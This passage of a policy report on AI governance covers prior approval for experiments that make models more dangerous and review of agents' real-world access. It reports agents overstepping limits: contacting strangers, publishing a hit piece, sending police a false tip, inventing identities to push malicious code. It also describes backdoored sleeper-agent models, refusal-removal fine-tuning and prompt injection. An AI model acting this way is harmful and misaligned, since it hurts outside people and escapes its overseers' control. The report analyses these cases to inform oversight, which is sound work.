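The DeepMind review examined in more depth a single argument, DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that it lacked sufficient ability. The reviewers replied that one bad change can do great damage without any stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Knight Capital's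 loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model.

### Capability as a trigger for government review

Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in when the government would get involved. The MONITOR Act relies on approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies would know less about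 what a model had to pass.

Approval before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Evaluators inside the company could at least have questioned the test's security beforehand. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal use and training, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

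Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The Astra case supports his doubt. OpenAI's definition depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be, and the company needed expert judgement as well as test scores to apply it. A regulator using the same definition would have wide discretion, and a company whose model was blocked could fairly ask what result would have cleared the model.

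A law could narrow that discretion even though the tests are inexact. It could require the regulator to publish the kinds of evidence it will accept, use testers the developer does not choose, decide by a deadline and give written reasons. It should also state who bears the burden of proof when results are unclear. If the regulator has to prove danger, companies will have little reason to build harder tests. If the developer has to rule out danger, almost every frontier model will soon need a full review, because existing tests can no longer do so.

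## Should experiments that make a model more dangerous need prior approval?

Capability thresholds apply to whatever skills a model turns out to have, but some researchers set out to give a model a dangerous skill or tendency. Because they know their goal before they begin, a rule could make them get approval first, while reviewers can still change any part of the experiment. The US government has spent more than 20 years trying to write this kind of rule for biology, with mixed results. A version for AI makes sense for a small number of powerful models, but it would do more harm than good if it covered every experiment that makes a model behave badly.

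### How biology came to have such a rule

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Research Council report usually called the Fink report, recommended prior review for seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a microbe resist drugs or let it infect new species.

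The dispute grew in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus able to pass between mammals. Bird flu researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013, and the US government published new rules a month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The health department took until December 2017 to issue rules on whether to fund similar experiments, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that a new policy issued that year was much clearer than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect.

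The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has two elements. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one listed outcome, and it must be able to cause significant negative consequences for society. There are seven listed outcomes:

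- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
- helping it resist useful treatments or evade detection
- making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

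These outcomes are nearly the same as those in a 2012 US policy, which in turn resembled the Fink report's. The main change is which organisms the policy covers. The 2012 policy covered 15 named agents and toxins, so scientists could quickly check the list, but a laboratory working on an unlisted virus escaped review however dangerous its plans were. The 2026 policy covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials.

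That definition is so broad that whether an experiment needs review depends mostly on the judgement about its consequences. Bread mould counts as a biological agent because it spoils food. If a student bred a mould that resisted a farm fungicide, the experiment would have a listed outcome, and only the judgement that resistant bread mould could not seriously harm society would keep it out of review. The new approach covers more than a list does, but it is much harder to check.

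### The line between banned and reviewable research

The policy also has a category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund after an independent federal body reviews it. The two categories differ in how likely a listed outcome is, assuming that it could seriously harm society.

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Researchers seek it, achieve it or run a substantial risk of it | Banned |
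| Relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" | Allowed after independent review |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No special review |

The U.S. government gives no numbers for "substantial" or "non-trivial". If experts estimate a 5% chance that a virus will become more transmissible, one official could ban the project and another could send it to review.

Reviewers of gain-of-function research in biology cannot approve a dangerous experiment in exchange for tighter laboratory security. A team's plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, so the review mainly determines which experiments fall under the ban. The government does want reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. A prior-approval rule for AI would be less strict, because reviewers could allow a dangerous experiment under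 certain conditions.

The ban applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research against the definitions, including privately funded projects. The government only encourages wholly private laboratories to do the same, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

### Tuberculosis research and the 2025 pause

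Scientists had already seen the effects of a loose definition in Trump's 2025 order, which suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function until a new policy was ready. Experts told *Science* that the order was vague and too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. In June 2025, the National Institutes of Health announced that it would also end support for such research in countries of concern or places without adequate oversight.

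By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an HIV and tuberculosis research and campaign group. A further 172 were at risk. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under the outcome that covers drug resistance and evading detection. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or survives the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

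How the list grew is disputed. The Washington Post reported that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had overruled the agency's experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH replied that staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which projects were dangerous and shortened the list, and that Memoli had told them to submit all of it. In both accounts, a senior official reversed specialists who had narrowed the list. NIH was pausing everything that might meet the definition, which is defensible in a short emergency but would be a poor permanent rule.

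The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the stop-work orders had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. Many of these organisations represent scientists who depend on federal grants, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their complaint about inconsistent guidance is credible, because NIH's statement describes a disagreement among its officials about what to include.

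The 2026 policy has not settled the matter. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, as saying that the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM predicted it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. It had 120 days, until mid-November, to do so, and by then some of the projects had been waiting for more than a year.

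### Why computer work falls outside the ban

The 2026 policy applies when a team plans to make or alter a dangerous agent that it designed on a computer. It does not ban purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a listed country or institution. A US university could therefore use federal money to train a model that designs more transmissible viruses, and the ban would apply only when someone planned to make one of those viruses.

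One practical reason is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and many designs would fail in a living cell. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes this point and describes a second policy, from 5 November, that adds a check before a design is made into a physical agent. Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers who vet customers and the sequences they order. These duties fall on suppliers and buyers rather than on developers of design tools.

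This check depends on how well the screening works. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the US standards agency, NIST, that current tools might fail to detect dangerous sequences designed by AI. Copies of a model can also end up in places where nobody screens DNA orders. A 2024 opinion article, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, had called for government rules on AI tools and for the government to extend its pathogen policy to research it doesn't fund. The White House has instead promised that a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

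### Three kinds of AI experiment

#### A drug-design model that found poisons

In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reported that they had used a drug-design model to generate toxic molecules for a conference on the misuse of new technology. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents and new compounds. The company did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

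The scientists wrote in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that they had never before thought about how people might misuse their work. The 2026 biology policy would not have stopped them because the work was purely computational and, separately, because nerve agents are chemicals rather than biological agents.

#### Models with deliberate flaws

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it, much as biologists study diseases in mice. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well in most conversations and badly when a particular cue appeared. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training, but it persisted, especially in the largest models. One method taught models to recognise the cue better, which made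 the flaw harder to find. The researchers could tell that the training had failed only because they already knew the flaw was there.

Researchers sometimes create the flaw by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Experts the researchers surveyed before publication found the result very surprising. Another team later produced the same effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

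#### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a more worrying kind of experiment before it published the weights of gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download, in August 2025. Developers usually test whether a downloadable model refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker can train the refusals away, so these tests are a poor measure of the risk of misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what a skilled attacker would do, so that OpenAI could see the result before release.

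OpenAI researchers tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained it to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles. They compared the results mainly with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold for danger in both fields.

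| Tests | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on the rest | Generally ahead, often within the margin of error |
| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking puzzles | Behind | No comparison |
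| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | No comparison |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company did not release its modified versions of the model and described its methods only in outline.

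The comparison with other downloadable models was unequal because those models did not get the same extra training, so their worst case was probably closer to that of gpt-oss than it appears in the table. The researchers also admit that they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Although SecureBio helped with some tests, OpenAI chose the standard and made the decision about a product it wanted to release.

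The study is still a good example of why such experiments are useful, because it also tested a popular safeguard, filtering the training data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model without the cut. This does not show that stricter filtering would fail. Evo 2's developers, for example, took the much stronger step of excluding a whole class of viruses.

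### Arguments for prior approval

Theft is the most obvious danger, because a thief would get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests and already has the extra training. This matters most when the training was expensive. Removing refusals is easy, so stealing a model changed only in that way saves little work, but stealing one whose extra training cost millions of dollars would give a poorer group something it could not make for itself.

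Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The risk rises with the number of people who have a copy. If each laboratory with a copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance that at least one of 20 laboratories leaks it that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A single laboratory that keeps its copy for five years has about a 10% chance of leaking it, so deleting the model when the experiment ends would remove most of the risk.

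Publishing a method may do more damage than losing one model, because other people can apply the method to stronger models later. This argument is weak for methods that are already widely known, such as those for removing refusals, but stronger for a new way to give a model a rare skill, since nobody can take back a published method. Wallace and colleagues considered this risk and decided that a general description was safe to publish.

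The last argument concerns accidents. A small model that gives malicious advice in a chat window can do little by itself, but if a team trained a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills to evade its monitors, a mistake in the test environment could lead to a real attack. However, the Hugging Face breach began with an ordinary hacking test, so a rule that covered only experiments meant to make a model more dangerous would not have applied.

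### Arguments against

Critics of the comparison with biology point out that an escaped virus can infect people without anyone's help, while a stolen model file does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable hardware. This difference justifies a lighter rule for most models. However, a file that thousands of people have downloaded is available for good, whereas an outbreak can end. The difference in how they spread also shrinks as models get better at hacking, because a model that can break into well-protected computers may be able to copy itself onto them.

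Most model organisms are harmless. A half-billion-parameter model with malicious opinions is still bad at nearly everything, so reviewing it would waste time. The need for review should depend on what a model can do in the relevant field rather than on its size, because the drug-design model that generated nerve agents was far smaller than a modern chatbot.

Many safety researchers would worry more about losing the experiments. Testing a lie detector for models requires a model that is known to lie, and OpenAI could not have estimated the worst case for gpt-oss without producing something close to it. The tuberculosis suspensions are a warning that a rule based only on dangerous outcomes will catch a large share of defensive work, because researchers who study a danger have to handle it. The US biology policy gives its reviewers a target of 90 days, and in that time an AI company may have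 replaced the model under study. These are good reasons for a narrow rule with fast decisions, but weaker reasons to have no rule for the most capable models, where safety researchers can cause an accident as easily as anyone else.

The strongest objection to prior approval is that ordinary research makes models more dangerous than these experiments do. The gpt-oss study supports this objection. Training on hacking puzzles improved the model's score on the hardest ones by less than the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's o3 was better at hacking because it was a better model overall. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a browser, so the experiment revealed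 ability that the model largely had already.

A rule based on intent would require review when a safety team deliberately raises a dangerous ability by four points, but not when a company trains its next general model, which might raise it by 40. It would also reward companies for calling dangerous work "product development". But this objection applies mainly to abilities. Ordinary training is not supposed to make a model deceive its users or sabotage its successors, so an experiment that does this on purpose may produce behavior that would not otherwise exist.

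### What a definition for AI would need

Neither US biology policy nor the EU's AI Act, which excludes most research, requires prior approval for experiments that make a model more dangerous. A workable rule could have three conditions.

- Outcome: the team intends to give a model a listed ability or tendency, or relevant experts would expect the experiment to do so with more than a trivial likelihood. The list could include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, self-copying, the loss of safeguards, and a tendency to deceive people, evade monitoring or resist shutdown.
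- Capability floor: the model that the team expects to end up with is at or near a level of ability that already calls for special safeguards, such as OpenAI's High threshold.
- Access: people outside a short, named list could get the weights or use the model, or the model could reach systems outside its test environment.

An experiment that meets all three conditions would need approval. If it meets the outcome condition and is above the floor, but access is tight, the team would register the experiment and go ahead, then seek approval before sharing the model with anyone else. Models at the top level, such as those OpenAI rates Critical, should need approval even when access is tight, because a mistake about security could be irreversible.

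The outcome condition uses the biology policy's test of what experts would expect, so it too can miss dangers they don't foresee. Experts did not expect emergent misalignment, and the Australian team did not expect its mousepox virus. The rule would also need to require researchers to stop and report surprises. In biology, a scientist whose federally funded project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

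The capability floor, which exempts small models from the rule, should be a fixed level of ability rather than a comparison with models already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could make public models dangerous without any single step looking important. A comparison would be easier to defend to researchers, though, since a model that adds nothing new seems to do no harm. Specialised models have to be tested in their own field, because a protein model would fail a general exam.

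The access condition lets teams avoid full approval by making the work safer, for example by keeping a single copy of the model in a secure system and deleting it afterwards. The condition would fail if companies counted their usual customer controls as tight access. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had got around its biology safeguards, including its regional access limits, although it did not claim that they meant harm.

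Here is how three experiments would fare.

| Experiment | Outcome | Above the floor? | Tight access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student trains a half-billion-parameter model to give malicious advice and posts it online | Intended | No | No | No review |
| OpenAI trains gpt-oss to help with biology and hacking, and keeps the modified weights | Intended | Possibly | Yes | Registration |
| A company trains one of the strongest current models to write better software, for use by all its staff | Foreseeable | Yes | No | Approval |

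The student's model would be a nuisance at worst, and the rule leaves it alone.

The gpt-oss case depends on how people apply the floor. OpenAI ran the study partly because it did not know whether the model could reach the High threshold, and it had just treated another of its models as High in biology. A sensible reviewer would take that doubt as putting the model "near the level". OpenAI could still have gone ahead at once, because it kept the modified weights in-house. The bigger decision was whether to release the original gpt-oss. A rule about experiments does not cover that decision, so releases would still need a separate trigger.

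In the software case, the developers don't intend to create a hacking tool, but the skills that help people write secure code also help them attack insecure code. The rule would therefore cover much of the ordinary training at leading companies, and some people will see this as proof that it is too broad. Removing the word "expect" from the outcome condition would narrow the rule, but it would also exempt the training that raises danger the most, and almost no one except safety researchers would need permission. A better remedy is a single approval for a planned series of training runs, which could be part of the risk assessment that Amodei wants before each new frontier model. Reviewing the runs together would also catch a large increase in ability that a team had split into small steps.

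### Why the rule should come before publication

In the United States, a rule requiring approval before researchers publish a method or model would face a constitutional obstacle. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which means stopping a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers keep publishing a secret government history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

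Courts have applied some of this protection to software. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

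The law is unsettled on whether the protection extends to model weights. A court might treat weights more like a machine than a book, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation, and people share them mainly so that computers can run them. But researchers also publish weights, as they do data, so that others can check their results. A paper that explains how to make a model more dangerous has a much clearer claim to protection than the model does.

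Bird flu researchers went through a milder version of this conflict. In late 2011 a government advisory board recommended that two journals leave out key details of experiments that had let the virus pass between mammals. The next year the board changed its mind about revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in full. Under the 2026 biology policy, journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for risky research, but the U.S. government does not require them to. The government does let funding agencies attach information-handling conditions to grants, which is easier to defend because scientists can turn the money down.

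The government cannot attach grant conditions to research that an AI company pays for itself. A law could still regulate what the company does before it publishes, such as training a dangerous model, storing the weights carelessly or giving outsiders access. Courts would probably accept such a law more readily than one requiring a licence to publish, though a company could argue that the experiment is part of its protected research. After the experiment, the government would have little power over what the researchers wrote. Reviewers should therefore discuss publication with the team before approving the work, and ask it to agree on which details to leave out.

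## When should giving an AI agent real-world access require review?

An access-based trigger requires review when someone gives an AI agent a particular means of acting on the world, such as a browser, a password or a payment card. It would cover someone who connects an ordinary, unmodified model to an email account, which a rule about dangerous experiments would not. The trigger is easy to check when an organisation grants access deliberately. It works badly when access builds up in small steps, when individual users grant it, or when a test environment has a way out that nobody knows about.

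### One model, five kinds of access

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system's affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. These affordances determine how much of its skill the system can use in a given setting.

Suppose a model that helps a chemical company confuses two substances with similar names. The damage depends on what the model can reach.

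| What the agent can use | Result of the mistake |
|---|---|
| A sealed test environment | A wrong answer in a log |
| A web browser | An enquiry to a supplier about the wrong substance |
| The company's passwords | A wrong entry in the stock database that other staff rely on |
| The company's bank account | A paid order for the wrong substance |
| Laboratory robots | The wrong substance in an experiment, and possibly a fire |

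The first row is safe only if nobody acts on the answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that even a model that only writes text has indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. That influence can extend to physical equipment. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude helped Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts work with a robot dog. They got more done, and faster, than a team without Claude.

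An organisation can give an AI system access to a resource and use permissions to limit what the system does with it. In an example from *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026), an AI system handles an analyst's handwritten notes, some lines of which lack a secrecy marking. The system can access the notes but may not add markings or summarise the unmarked lines. The aim is to give a system only the access its task needs. Companies have a reason to grant more, since greater access lets a system do harder tasks, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that it also makes the system harder for its developers to oversee.

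### Grading agents

A scale by Feng and colleagues grades agents by how much the user still does:

- Level 1: the user directs the agent and makes the decisions.
- Level 2: the user and the agent plan and work together.
- Level 3: the agent leads and consults the user.
- Level 4: the agent asks the user only for approval at certain points.
- Level 5: the agent acts alone and the user watches.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to 30 widely used agents. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Agents that automate office work often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, starting by themselves when, for example, an email arrived.

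The scale is a poor trigger on its own because it measures how easily a person can step in, not what happens if nobody does. A level 5 agent that sorts photographs in one folder could run for a year without hurting anyone, while a level 2 agent with payroll access could do serious damage after one careless approval. A single product can also span several levels, from ordinary chat at level 1 to long research tasks at level 3 or above.

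*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) sorts risks by what an agent can do instead. Internet access exposes it to prompt injection, in which a malicious website plants instructions that the agent then follows. Access to files can expose personal data, and control of computer systems can leave them misconfigured or overloaded. This is a better basis for a trigger, because reviewers can work out the main risks from a list of the agent's access. They also need to consider combinations, since an agent that can read both private files and untrusted websites might follow a planted instruction to send the files to a stranger. Staufer and colleagues report that security researchers found ways in 2025 to extract data from services connected to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

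Developers publish little that would help a reviewer. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it, although the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them. The index relies on public information, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries, so some developers may have done tests they did not publish. It describes the market as of 31 December 2025.

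### Agents that reached strangers

#### AI Village

The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work together in public. Sage gave the agents computers, a group chat and a way to send email. On 22 December 2025, it told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could and to get confirmation that people appreciated these acts.

AI Digest's project log, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, mostly to software developers and educators. Claude wrote the log's summary, which warns that it may contain errors, but other people confirm the main events. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, traced an email that had angered the software engineer Rob Pike back to the project. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop" to his. Sage then barred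 the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first and from posting on the code-sharing site GitHub.

No rule appears to have required review beforehand. Gizmodo reports that Sage's director defended the project as a way to observe how agents behave. By that description, the study was about the agents, so the recipients might not have counted as human subjects even at a university. The agents had also done roughly what Sage asked, so a rule requiring review only after an agent disobeys would have missed the case.

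#### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose stock and set prices. It could email wholesalers, but in the first phase those emails went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesalers.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent a customer database, better web search and a browser, and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise it. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but calls the results mixed, so it isn't clear that an AI supervisor can replace human review.

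The first phase posed little risk to people outside the project. The customers were mainly Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic bore the loss when the agent priced something badly. As a private company, Anthropic had no duty to consult an IRB, and selling snacks is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Light review was reasonable for that phase, but the browser and the links to suppliers in the second phase warranted a new review.

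#### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets anyone set up an AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. According to his account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project requires that a human who understands any new code be involved. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

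The agent's anonymous operator later described the set-up, and Shambaugh published the description in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had its own accounts, a website, and standing instructions to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking. The operator says that nobody reviewed the hit piece before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates, but in the first two cases the agent could publish without review.

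The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual computer to protect personal data, which protected the operator but not Shambaugh. Matplotlib had a rule that stopped the code, but no rule covered the blog post.

#### Tests on the open internet

Two professional testers made similar mistakes in July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performed them. On one page it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive,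 but the instructions did not mention ordinary forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.

The other tester was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it gave agents open internet access in a hacking test so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters and some tasks were faulty, so the rate does not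 apply to ordinary use.

Anthropic's test used a model the company had released months earlier, so a review tied to release would have come too early to consider this use. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Where to draw the line

Six kinds of access are plausible triggers. The table tests each against the five cases.

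| Review if the agent can... | Cases covered | Harmless work also covered |
|---|---|---|
| Contact outsiders | AI Village, MJ Rathbun, the police tip, AISI's test, possibly Vend's second phase | A restaurant's booking assistant |
| Take irreversible actions | Arguably all five | Deleting old drafts |
| Spend money | Project Vend | Buying a train ticket |
| Use credentials to live systems | None, unless an agent's own accounts count | Most coding assistants in companies |
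| Operate physical equipment | None | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Create other agents | None | Splitting a search between copies |

Whether an agent contacts outsiders is the most useful test for requiring review in these cases. However, the sample over-represents incidents involving outsiders, because they complain in public, while companies can keep their own accidents quiet. For example, the public may never hear about an agent that wrecks its owner's database. Even harm to outsiders can stay hidden. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed before Reuters reported it.

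Whether an agent needs review should depend on what it is technically able to do. An agent counts as able to contact outsiders if it can send, post, upload or submit anything, including a web form, outside its own organisation without a person approving each item. Instructing the agent not to do something should not exempt it, since the police tip got past a list of forbidden actions that looked thorough. Blocking everything except a short list of approved actions would have stopped the tip. Some browser agents ask for approval for payments and logins, but that is not enough either, because neither the thank-you emails nor the blog post involved a payment.

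Irreversibility is too vague to trigger review. Nobody can unsend an email, so this criterion would cover nearly every agent that communicates. It is more useful for deciding how thorough a review should be.

A spending limit has to apply to an agent's total spending, because an agent limited to $50 per purchase can spend $730,000 in a year if it makes 40 purchases a day.

Review of an agent's credentials should depend mainly on whether they let it change a system or only read it. An agent that can alter records other people depend on should go to review, and so should one that can read sensitive records while it has internet access. An agent that only reads a public price list should not need review.

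An AI agent's access to physical equipment needs review if the equipment can injure someone or handle dangerous material. The same robot arm might move water one day and a virus the next, so the material matters as much as the machine. This criterion will probably matter more soon, because Anthropic has begun previewing a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with research laboratories and manufacturers as the first users.

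An agent that creates other agents should not be able to escape a limit by delegating. If it may not spend money, the agents it creates may not either, and reviewers should judge the whole group's access together. These rules would not cover every way access can pass between agents. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

A workable rule would require review when an agent can contact outsiders, spend more than a set total, change live systems or control hazardous equipment. The access of any agents it creates should count towards each trigger. Project Vend's first phase would have needed at most a short review, because of the agent's spending.

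### What makes access easy to check

Someone has to issue an account, password or card before an agent can use it, and computer systems usually record who did so and when. This trigger therefore occurs at a definite moment before the agent can do harm, and an auditor can later check it against the records. Few other triggers have both advantages. A compute threshold also applies early, but reviewers cannot tell from it what anyone later does with the model.

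A team can avoid review by withholding the access, which removes most of the danger. But it could also avoid review by having a person approve every message without reading it. At 30 seconds each, reading 200 messages a day would take 100 minutes, and few people would keep reading carefully for that long. Reviewers should ask how many approvals one person handles.

### How access escapes review

#### Small steps

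Suppose an employee lets an office agent read her calendar in January and her email in March. She lets it draft emails in May, send them to colleagues in July, and send them to anyone in September. In November she gives it access to the company's payment card, with a low limit. Each step saves her time and seems minor. By then, a fraudulent email could lead the agent to pay a false invoice and write to the supposed supplier to confirm it before anyone at the company had seen the original email.

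The September step would trigger review because it puts the agent in contact with outsiders. Reviewers who considered only that step would never see the card, and a later addition below the spending limit would not trigger another review. It would be better to compare the agent's total access with what reviewers last approved, and to have approvals expire, perhaps after six months. The company should also check again when it changes the underlying model, since AISI's old decision to allow internet access became unsafe even though the access had not changed.

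#### Millions of users

Ordinary people grant access to agents every day. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had each granted one new permission a week, that would have been 8 million decisions a week. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken 1.3 million hours a week, or about 33,000 people working full time.

Reviewers can instead examine a product's defaults, which vary a great deal. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before checkout, whereas Comet proceeded on its own once a user had started it. A rule could require developers to seek review before they first offer a permission to the public, and users would then see a warning and a request for confirmation. This would cover most people, because most use a few large products.

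It would not cover people who assemble their own agents. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The law also offers little help afterwards, because it is unsettled who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without being told to (Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*).

#### A way out that nobody noticed

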